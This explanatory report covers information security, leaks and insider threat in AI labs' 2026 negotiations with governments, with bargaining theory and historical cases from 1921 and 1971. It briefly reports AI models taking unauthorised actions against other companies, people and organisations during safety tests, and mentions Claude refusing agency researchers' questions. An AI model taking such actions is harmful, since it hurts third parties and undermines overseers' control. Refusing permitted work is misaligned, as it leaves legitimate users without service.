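# Information security and insider threat in AI labs' negotiations with governments

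## The talks, the secrets and the people who hold them

Information security means keeping information from people who should not have it, keeping it intact, and keeping it available to the people who need it. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others, known as frontier labs), this work used to mainly involve protecting the models and the know-how behind them. These companies now also negotiate with governments over military contracts, testing, audits and rules, so they need to keep secret what they want from the talks and what they would accept. Governments need to protect their own negotiating positions too, and they sometimes share government secrets with the labs.

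### The talks of 2026

The best-known dispute is over the terms on which the US Department of Defense may use commercial AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The talks broke down in February. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government forbid government contractors to use the company's products. In May eight other firms signed deals to put their AI on classified military networks for "lawful operational use". The Decoder, in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic sued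 in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. By mid-November it had challenged the Washington ruling, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Washington also wants to examine new models before they go on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, already does so under voluntary agreements with the labs. It had completed more than 40 assessments when SecureWorld published *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. In June President Trump signed an order for a further voluntary review of models with advanced hacking ability. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to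 the resulting framework. The government kept it private, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). In September a coalition of groups asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI) dates from 29 September. Its signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised four layers of control: internal controls on the models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The accord has no means of enforcing these promises. On 3 December, US officials and the companies agreed on some dates (CNA, *US administration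 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December, and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

Embedded evaluation goes further than an audit. An outside assessor works inside the lab with access to its systems and staff, so the lab has to negotiate what the assessor may see and whom they may tell.

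The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has also obtained access by agreement. In early June it confirmed a deal with Anthropic over Mythos, a model that had worried officials in Brussels and Washington since its launch in April, as PPC Land noted in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

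The talks between the United States and China have produced the least in writing. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The two governments then published slightly different texts, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The account from Xinhua, the Chinese state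 news agency, was less specific, saying that Xi had urged that AI stay under human control, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A day later Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Five kinds of secret

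People often use "lab secrets" to mean different things, some of which are worthless in a month while others stay dangerous for decades.

A party's negotiating position at a given moment is what it asks for, what it would settle for, and why. The most sensitive part is usually the reservation point, which is the worst terms the party would accept before walking away. A May draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days for its review, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order had 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An official who had known for certain that the big labs would accept 60 days would have had little reason to agree to 30. The other party therefore wants this information most, and rival labs want it too because they bargain with the same officials. The information loses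 most of its value when the parties sign, but regains some when a contract is up for renewal.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Hostile states and criminals are the obvious potential thieves. The file is worth stealing until an equally good model is freely available, which may not take long. Nolan describes the open-weight models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose files are public, as close to the American frontier. But a developer can't recover a stolen copy, and the thief can remove its safeguards. Testing before release adds to the risk. SecureWorld reported that developers sometimes give CAISI versions with the safeguards already reduced, so that its staff can probe for national-security risks. Anyone who stole such a version would have less work to do to remove the safeguards. The August framework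 aims to reduce the danger with high-security storage and detailed logs of who opens a model, according to Axios in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It also limits employees' access during the review, which Nolan took to mean that a company's staff might be unable to use their own model freely for a month.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it is in code, documents or someone's head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. Competitors want these insights, and so do states trying to catch up. An insight keeps its value until someone else discovers or publishes it, and its owner can't predict when that will happen. If one leaks, the lab loses part of its lead, and others may gain dangerous capabilities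 they could not have developed themselves.

Unpublished safety findings and incidents are more awkward, because disclosing them can do good as well as harm. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The testing contractor, Irregular, called it the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, Nolan reported. Other labs have a legitimate reason to want such findings early, since they can check their own set-ups for the same mistake. Regulators and the public also have legitimate reasons to want them, while attackers want to exploit them. The technical details of a flaw are dangerous until someone fixes it, but the fact that an incident took place can embarrass a company, or serve as evidence against it, for years. Government testers have incidents to report too. The UK's AI Security Institute,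 a government testing body, said that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own evaluations.

Governments also bring secrets to the talks. The June order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and for setting the threshold above which the review applies, as IAPP explained in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Foreign intelligence services would like to see those tests, and so would developers, because a developer who knew exactly where the threshold lay could keep a model just beneath it. A secret test stays useful until its contents get into a model's training data or the testers replace it. Disclosing military plans, by contrast, can get people killed, and the identity of an intelligence source can remain sensitive for as long as the source is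 alive. AI companies do come into contact with such plans. According to the law firm Steptoe in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), part of the government's evidence against Anthropic was that the company had said a potential Pentagon operation would violate Claude's terms of use, so someone at Anthropic evidently knew at least a little about the operation.

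### Insiders, leaks and need-to-know

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's information, including contractors, vendors' staff and visiting evaluators as well as employees. A government tester with a login at a lab is therefore an insider at the lab, and a lab engineer who works on a classified government network is an insider in the government. Insider threat is the risk that an insider harms the organisation through that access, whether deliberately, carelessly or under coercion.

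Senior people can be insider risks too. In November the board of the chip maker Nvidia was reviewing the conduct of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The suspicion is unproven. China's foreign ministry called it groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised company secrets or national security, according to The Straits Times. Huang had attended the Trump-Xi summits in May and September. He has since resigned, KJZZ reported. Security staff have to look into a case like this whether or not the suspicion turns out to be true, because people who never meant any harm can still be coerced or cultivated.

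A leak is an insider's unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. Theft by a burglar or hacker is a different problem with different defences. The main defence against leaks is need-to-know, the rule that a person receives only the information that a specific task requires. Even a loyal and careful colleague does not get a file he doesn't need for his work.

Classification is a government's formal system for marking information by the damage its disclosure would do. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, which follows a background check, and a need to know the contents. Disclosing the document to someone unauthorized can be a crime. A strategy paper that a lab stamps "confidential" is not classified. Employment contracts, nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law protect it instead. These protections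 are weaker and leave more room for a leak by an employee who believes the public ought to know.

All of this concerns confidentiality, the first of the three things that information security protects. Sabotage means altering a system so that it no longer does what its users think it does. In a loss of service, the people who rely on a system cannot use it, even though it may be unaltered and its secrets safe. The court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mostly about sabotage and loss of service. On sabotage, the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon also feared a loss of service, because Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and people might die as a result. The court accepted that fear as reasonable and held, over one judge's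 dissent, that the government did not have to show malice by Anthropic. Precautions against one of these harms can make another worse. Limiting access to three people makes a system harder to leak from or tamper with, but also harder to repair outside working hours.

### One government in several roles

A government negotiating with a frontier lab has more aims, and more ways to pursue them, than the other side in an ordinary commercial negotiation. In the same quarter, it buys from the lab, sets rules for it, protects it from foreign spies and may be suing or investigating it.

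Anthropic's year is the extreme case. It had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of its models and lifted them after 18 days (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a risk to national security. Four days later Anthropic signed the accord at the White House. The Pentagon was still interested in Mythos for its cybersecurity skills, according to the 17 former national-security officials who asked the court in October to reconsider its ruling.

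One official can also hold more than one of these roles. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts noted that he is also a vice chair of the task force that is considering how to use existing liability law against them.

The government offers labs help with security. Campus Technology reported in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the June order requires safeguards for the models that companies submit, including measures on insider risk, nondisclosure and intellectual property. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some of the measures that would stop the most capable state spies may need government support. But a lab that talks to the government as its protector is also talking to a customer and a possible opponent in court. Along with Anthropic's remark about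 the operation, the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government learned of both as a customer and used them in the litigation. A company lawyer who has read that judgment will probably advise engineers to say less to their government counterparts, including about matters that the officials ought to hear.

These talks are also unusual in how few people can do the work. To bargain sensibly over a 30-day review, a negotiator has to know what testers can find out in 30 days, how much harm a month's delay would do, and what the other side would trade for a shorter review. The August framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", and a person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. Whoever defines them will be making a technical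 judgment and a concession at the same time. Few people in the labs can do that, and probably fewer in government. The same people are therefore likely to take part in several of these talks, and each will know something about the unreleased model, the last incident and the worst terms the company would accept. Need-to-know restrictions work less well here because a few people need nearly all the information, rather than many people each needing a little.

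## Negotiating positions and what their disclosure changes

A party's outside option is what it will do if the talks fail. A lab that can't agree with officials on testing might release its model anyway and hope that no law follows. The government might ask Congress for such a law, or stop buying from the lab. A party with a good outside option has little reason to accept bad terms, so the outside option largely determines its reservation point, the worst terms it will accept. There may be a range of terms between the two reservation points that both parties prefer to no deal. Negotiation theorists call this range the zone of possible agreement. If it doesn't exist, even skilled negotiators can't reach a deal that both sides want.

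### Who gets the days

Suppose a lab and a government are negotiating over how long officials may test a new model before its release. (The figures are invented.) The lab would accept at most 30 days, because a longer delay would hurt it more than defying the government. The government needs at least 14, because its testers can't finish in less. The zone of possible agreement therefore runs from 14 to 30 days. The lab wants a shorter period within it and the government a longer one, but neither knows the other's limit. If they bargain equally well and can wait equally long, an even split gives them 22 days.

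Now suppose someone leaks the lab's limit. The government's negotiator can ask for 30 days and refuse to move, knowing that the lab will reluctantly sign. Compared with the even split, the lab loses eight days. A sensible official might settle for 28 to keep some goodwill for the next negotiation, but that would be the official's choice. If the government's limit leaks instead, the lab can hold out for 14, and the testers lose eight days of work. In both cases, the leak changes who gets most of the zone but not its size.

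If both limits leak, and both parties know it, neither can bluff. The result then depends on who can wait longer, who can credibly make a final offer, and what they consider fair. If the parties are evenly matched on these points, 22 days is again the obvious answer, and they could probably agree on it in an afternoon.

A leak can also do less damage than this. The official who receives the lab's memo may suspect that the lab's leaders planted it. If the lab finds out about the leak in time, it can change its limit, for instance by signing a customer contract with heavy penalties for late delivery. An official whose boss wants to announce a deal on Friday may not be able to hold out for the thirtieth day, even if he knows the lab would eventually give in.

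### What hidden limits cost

Secrecy protects each party's share of a deal, but it can also prevent the deal. Suppose the lab would accept a test of up to 16 days and the government still needs at least 14. The lab, hoping for a shorter test, insists that it could never accept more than 12 days, and the government insists on 18. Each believes the other, so they walk away, though both would have preferred a 15-day test to no deal. If both had disclosed their limits, they would have seen that a deal was possible. But neither wants to go first, because a party that discloses alone is in the same position as one whose limit has leaked.

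Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully remove this problem. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to himself but can only assign probabilities to what it is worth to the other, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. They could haggle, submit sealed bids, or each confide in a mediator, but no procedure can meet three conditions at once: they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to subsidise the procedure.

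A buyer who values the object highly will pretend to value it less unless the procedure rewards honesty, and the seller likewise has reason to overstate its value to him. On average, the rewards needed to keep both of them honest add up to more than the trades are worth. So either an outsider pays the difference, or some worthwhile trades have to fail so that misstating a value carries a risk. Even a perfectly discreet mediator doesn't solve this, because the parties have the same reasons to mislead him. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle talks between labs and governments by having each side confidentially tell a trusted third person its limit.

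Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure simple enough for the loss to be calculated. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers. In the version described in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), they trade at a price halfway between the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose that each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both offered their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer who bids a little below his value gets a better price on the trades that still go through and loses only those that would have earned him very little.

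In the standard solution, an equilibrium where neither party could do better by changing its strategy alone, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They trade only if the bid is at least as high as the ask, which requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 bids about 0.48, while a seller who values it at 0.4 asks for about 0.52. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

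If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. This average includes the half of all cases in which the seller values the object more, which count as zero. With the shaded offers, the average gain is 9/64, or about 84% as much. Seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades fail, but in all of these the parties had less than 1/4 to gain between them. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would do better on average with these values.

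The 84% follows from the example's assumptions and is not an estimate for real talks. The theorem also applies only when there is real doubt about whether any terms would suit both sides. If everybody knows that a 20-day test would suit both the lab and the government, they can agree to it. Talks about the length of a test are probably often like this, once both sides have accepted that there will be one.

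Hidden limits can delay agreement even when a deal acceptable to both sides exists. Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models bargaining over many rounds in which each side is unsure of the other's limit. The parties have to reveal something about their limits before they can agree. Any party can claim that it is able to wait, so it often has to prove it by waiting, which delays the deal. For a lab with a finished model, or a government worried about a dangerous one, a month's delay could matter more than the eight days in dispute.

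The case for disclosing a party's reasons is stronger than the case for disclosing its limits. Perhaps the lab mostly fears delay, while the government mostly wants to test a version of the model with its safeguards reduced. If both say so, they can agree on a short test with deeper access without revealing how many days they would have accepted. That may suit both better than 22 days with the ordinary version. A lab that marks its whole strategy paper "confidential" and forbids its negotiators to discuss any of it will miss deals like this.

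### Tying one's own hands

A party can sometimes gain by announcing its limit publicly. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator who makes it very damaging for himself to back down can force the other side to back down instead. Suppose the chief executive of the lab that would accept 30 days publicly promises customers that no government test will delay the model by more than 20. If breaking that promise would hurt the company more than a failed negotiation, its reservation point has moved to 20. The zone of possible agreement now runs from 14 to 20 days, and an even split gives 17 days instead of 22, a gain of five days for the lab.

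The government can make public promises too. If a minister promises voters in the same week that testing will last at least 25 days, no zone of agreement is left. How often mutual promises end in breakdown depends on how much each side loses by going back on them. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), a preliminary paper, models parties who are uncertain about that loss. It finds no disagreement in equilibrium when both face the same uncertain loss, or when each faces a separate one and large losses are likely enough. Models in which backing down carries either no loss or a prohibitive one give very different results, so it is hard to say in general whether a public red line is shrewd or reckless.

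Negotiators can use constraints that already exist. In 1988 Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with the people at home who have to approve the result. The deals those people would approve limit what he can sign. If they would approve only a few, he can truthfully say that he wants to agree but his legislature would refuse, and the other side may have to give way. If too few deals are acceptable on both sides, the talks fail. A lab's negotiator can point to a board, employees and customers, and officials will want to know how strongly these people would really object.

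Publicity has another cost, which David Stasavage examined in 2004. Voters watching a negotiation often can't tell whether their representative shares their interests, so he may take a hard line to look loyal, even when a compromise would serve them better. Behind closed doors he has less reason to posture, but voters are also less likely to notice if he is serving somebody else. This loss of oversight is a real objection to secrecy in talks about public safety, however well the negotiators do.

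### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had prepared a proposal and kept it secret. At the first session, on 12 November, he told the delegates to stop building large warships, scrap existing ones that he specified, and keep their fleets to a fixed ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans and the British wanted a ratio of 5-5-3, which would give Japan three units of naval strength for every five held by each of them. Japan wanted 3.5. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

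Tokyo cabled its delegation's instructions in code. The Black Chamber, a small American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, had broken that code and could read the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. The Americans held out and got 5-5-3. This looks like the one-sided leak in the testing example, with the final terms set at the victim's reservation point.

Official American accounts give the codebreakers much of the credit, though the institutions behind them have some reason to be proud of the story. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, says the Americans out-negotiated the Japanese thanks to Yardley's work. The US Army, which had funded the bureau jointly with the State Department, wrote that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept gave Washington a "powerful negotiating position".

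The historian John Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is more cautious. He accepts that the decrypted cables helped the Americans push Japan down to 5-5-3, but thinks the same ratio might have emerged anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded it and both had strong bargaining positions. The New York Times had also guessed Japan's limit without breaking any codes. The cables certainly gave Hughes's team confidence that Japan would give in if they held firm. That matters to a negotiator who would otherwise wonder whether to offer 3.25, but we can't know whether the outcome would have been different without it.

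The ratio was only part of the deal. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on the fortification of American and British bases in the western Pacific, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for those bases. The trade left Japan dominant in its own waters. Ferris adds that Japan scrapped far fewer ships than either the United States or Britain, and would have fallen further behind if the building race had continued. The Americans got the ratio they wanted, but it is unclear whether they came out ahead overall.

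Holding the talks in Washington helped the American codebreakers. British codebreakers could read both American and Japanese codes, but they learned little of importance because Tokyo sent its key instructions to Washington on cables that Britain couldn't tap. Hughes's surprise proposal also helped the Americans, because delegations that had arrived with a prepared script had to consult their governments, which produced more telegrams to intercept. Similarly, a government that surprises a lab's negotiators with a new demand will prompt many hurried messages to head office about what terms the company can accept.

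Later conferences are a partial test of what happens when one party knows the others' positions. At Geneva in 1927, Britain read the main American and Japanese codes, but the talks still collapsed because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match. Knowing the limits didn't help because no agreement fell within both countries' limits.

At the London naval conference of 1930, Britain read every delegation's telegrams, and its chief negotiator, Robert Craigie, used them to work out a compromise that both the Americans and the Japanese could accept. The United States kept its right to 18 heavy cruisers but offered not to begin three of them until the end of the treaty period. In practice this gave Japan close to the 70% of American heavy cruiser strength it wanted. Ferris thinks Craigie might have managed this without the codebreakers, though with much more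 difficulty.

The same conference shows how disclosure can help the party whose secrets get out. Japan's civilian delegates openly acknowledged their quarrel with their own navy, which strengthened their bargaining position in the way Putnam later described. The intercepted telegrams showed the British that the quarrel was real and made them more willing to compromise.

In 1930 and 1931 the public learned of the codebreaking at Washington and of British and American pressure on Tokyo during the London talks. Ferris argues that this discredited the treaties in Japan, along with the liberal politicians who had signed them, and helped to push the country towards war. That is a large effect to attribute to a disclosure, and Japan had other reasons to turn against the treaties. Still, the Americans had obtained their ratio partly through codebreaking, and the agreement became harder to defend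 once the public knew this.

### The SALT story of July 1971

Fifty years later the American position got out. The United States and the Soviet Union were in Helsinki for a round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on limiting nuclear missiles and the defences against them. On 20 July 1971 the National Security Council's Top Secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 120* (1971) gave the American delegation further instructions. Three days later the New York Times ran a story by William Beecher about the American position.

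President Nixon was furious about the story, which drew on a leaked memo, according to the 24 July diary entry of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman (Nixon Presidential Library, 1971). Nixon wanted everyone who had had access to the memo to take a lie-detector test by the end of the weekend, and told his aides to cancel people's tennis games and trips to Bermuda. He was also angry about a second leak, concerning a diplomatic appointment, which Haldeman looked into and found to be minor.

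Nixon met his aides John Ehrlichman and Egil Krogh the same day. A note in the Nixon Presidential Library's *July 24, 1971 Conversation Between Nixon, Krogh and Ehrlichman* attributes the meeting to his concern about SALT leaks. In another transcript, in the library's *Tape Subject Log* (2006), Ehrlichman tells Nixon that the prime suspect is a Defense Department official who had access to the documents and had apparently spent two hours with Beecher that week. They planned to give him a lie-detector test first and test others if he didn't "pan out".

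An effect on the talks themselves is much harder to find. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2024) lists among its topics a leak of the proposal before its presentation to the Soviets and the effect on the negotiations. People in the White House were therefore worried about damage, but their worry the day after publication isn't evidence that any damage followed.

The damage also depends on what leaked. Nixon claimed in his memoirs that it was the American fallback position, which would have been about as bad as Japan's loss in 1921. A conservative critic of the talks later argued that Beecher had only described the deal that American diplomats were offering. If so, the Soviets would soon have heard it from the delegation, and the story told them a few days early.

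In any case, Moscow had a better source in Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who had been bargaining privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, since January. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Kissinger had offered to accept a treaty on missile defences if the Soviets would freeze new land-based missiles and keep working on offensive limits. Senior American national-security officials didn't know about these talks, so Dobrynin may have known more about the American position than some of the people Nixon wanted to subject to lie-detector tests.

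The record shows no obvious change in the negotiations after the leak. The index to the official SALT documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian lists three sets of instructions for the Helsinki round. One came after the story, but the delegation had been receiving new instructions before it too. The two governments signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. The Americans might have got slightly better terms if Beecher had never published, but nobody can measure that. The documented effects are a hunt for the leaker and even greater White House distrust of its own officials.

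Unlike Tokyo in 1921, the White House knew on the day of publication what the Soviets had read. This probably mattered a great deal, because the White House could revise its position before relying on it again. Tokyo didn't know that anyone was reading its cables, so it kept sending its delegation's instructions in a code that the Americans had already broken.

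## How labs' positions have become public

AI labs' positions have mostly become public in simpler ways than codebreaking. The four main routes are leaks, plants, disclosures by the other side in the talks, and releases forced by courts or freedom-of-information laws. A plant looks like a leak, but the organisation's leaders have approved it.

Newspaper readers usually can't tell a leak from an authorised disclosure, because both reach them through anonymous sources. In January and February 2026, reporters citing "people familiar with the matter" described what Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted from their contract talks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These people may have been acting on their own, which would be a security problem for the two organisations, or their bosses may have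 sent them to bargain through the press. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, believed Anthropic was bargaining this way, and complained in a memo of 2 March that the company was using the talks for its own public relations.

Better security inside a lab can't stop government officials from publicly describing its position in unflattering terms. The same news coverage quoted Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying, in reference to the talks with Anthropic, that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

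Disclosure through litigation is also hard to guard against. When a company challenges a US agency's decision in court, the agency normally has to give the court the documents behind the decision, and many of these become public. Freedom-of-information laws also cover papers that labs send to officials, usually with exceptions for trade secrets. In 2023 Time magazine used a request under these laws to get a paper that OpenAI had sent to the European Commission in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models like its own should not automatically count as "high risk" under the AI Act. By the time the paper became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

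### Why some leaks go unpunished

Governments complain constantly about leaks but seldom prosecute anyone for them. Pozen (2013) argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that this leniency suits senior officials, who plant information anonymously to test an idea, send a signal or shape news coverage. A plant works best if the audience thinks it might be a real leak. If the government punished every real leak, people would correctly infer that any unpunished disclosure was a plant. Tolerating some leaks therefore keeps plants believable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks*, a summary of Pozen's article, adds that leaks act as a safety valve.

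Sagar (2013) attributes less strategy to officials. He thinks the US executive branch fails to stop leaks because the law, technology and public opinion all limit what it can do. A good test would be a case where officials could easily identify a leaker and lawfully punish them but chose not to. Such cases are hard for outsiders to find because agencies have no reason to publicise them.

A lab faces fewer of Sagar's constraints, since it can dismiss an employee without proving a crime. But it may still accept some risk of leaks because it values candour. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared his thoughts openly with staff in Slack messages and trusted them to keep quiet. He continued to do so as the company grew from a small research group into one of the most closely watched businesses in the world.

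### The Pentagon dispute of early 2026

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always included the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's security agency had nonetheless cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

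Both sides made their main positions public before anybody leaked a document, which made it harder for them to back down. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he repeated the argument in a New York Times interview on 12 February.

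On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

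OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that day. Within hours Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He called the kind of safeguards in OpenAI's deal "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had supported AI regulation, had not donated to Trump and had not given him "dictator-style praise".

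The leaked memo also made part of the Pentagon's position public. Amodei wrote that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He thought this phrase covered exactly the surveillance that worried him most, so Anthropic refused.

The talks continued after the ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that evening Amodei told a Morgan Stanley conference that Anthropic would try its "very best" to settle the dispute. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," and asked for a change to just one phrase. The same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter about the designation, and the technology news site The Information published the memo.

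Amodei apologised on 5 March for the tone of the memo, which he called "an out of date assessment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had neither leaked the memo nor told anyone else to, because "it is not in our interest to escalate this situation", according to The American Bazaar. The denial is plausible, since the memo insulted the president in the middle of the talks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that talks had resumed, but Michael said that no negotiation was active, according to Fortune (2026).

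According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing Anthropic's case in California, suspended the ban on 26 March and wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

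The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result in September under a different statute. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

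### Did the leak harden the Pentagon?

Albergotti's sources told him that the White House was looking for a way to de-escalate until the memo came out. They said the memo made officials furious and encouraged them to carry out the threatened designation.

The leak cannot have been the original cause of the designation, because Hegseth announced the designation five days before The Information published the memo and signed it the day before publication. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew about the memo when he signed. One of the memo's 2,000 readers could have shown it to an official privately, but the record contains no evidence of that.

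The leak may still have ended a chance to reverse the decision. Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth had signed, which would have made little sense if the designation could not be withdrawn or narrowed. The Information also saw signs before publication that Anthropic was seeking a compromise, and thought that a full apology might now be Amodei's best hope. A day after publication, Amodei had apologised and Michael was denying that any talks were active.

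But other things could have ended the talks. The parties still disagreed about surveillance, and Michael had already called Anthropic's behaviour "hostile" in a memo of 2 March. Albergotti's sources also had a reason to emphasise the leak, because doing so makes the designation look like Amodei's fault rather than a decision officials had already taken. The leak probably made a settlement less likely, but nobody outside the talks can say by how much.

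Fortune reported that the memo drew criticism from people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. The Pentagon also used the memo in court, citing it in Michael's declaration of 17 March. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth's determination hadn't mentioned the memo.

The memo showed officials what Amodei thought of them, which made it harder for them to compromise with him without looking weak. They already knew Anthropic's red lines, and the memo didn't reveal worse terms that the company would accept, so none of this resembles Japan's loss at Washington in 1921.

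### The emails in the court file

A court filing on 30 June made public the emails between Amodei and Michael (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). Michael had called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web (2026). Amodei had objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

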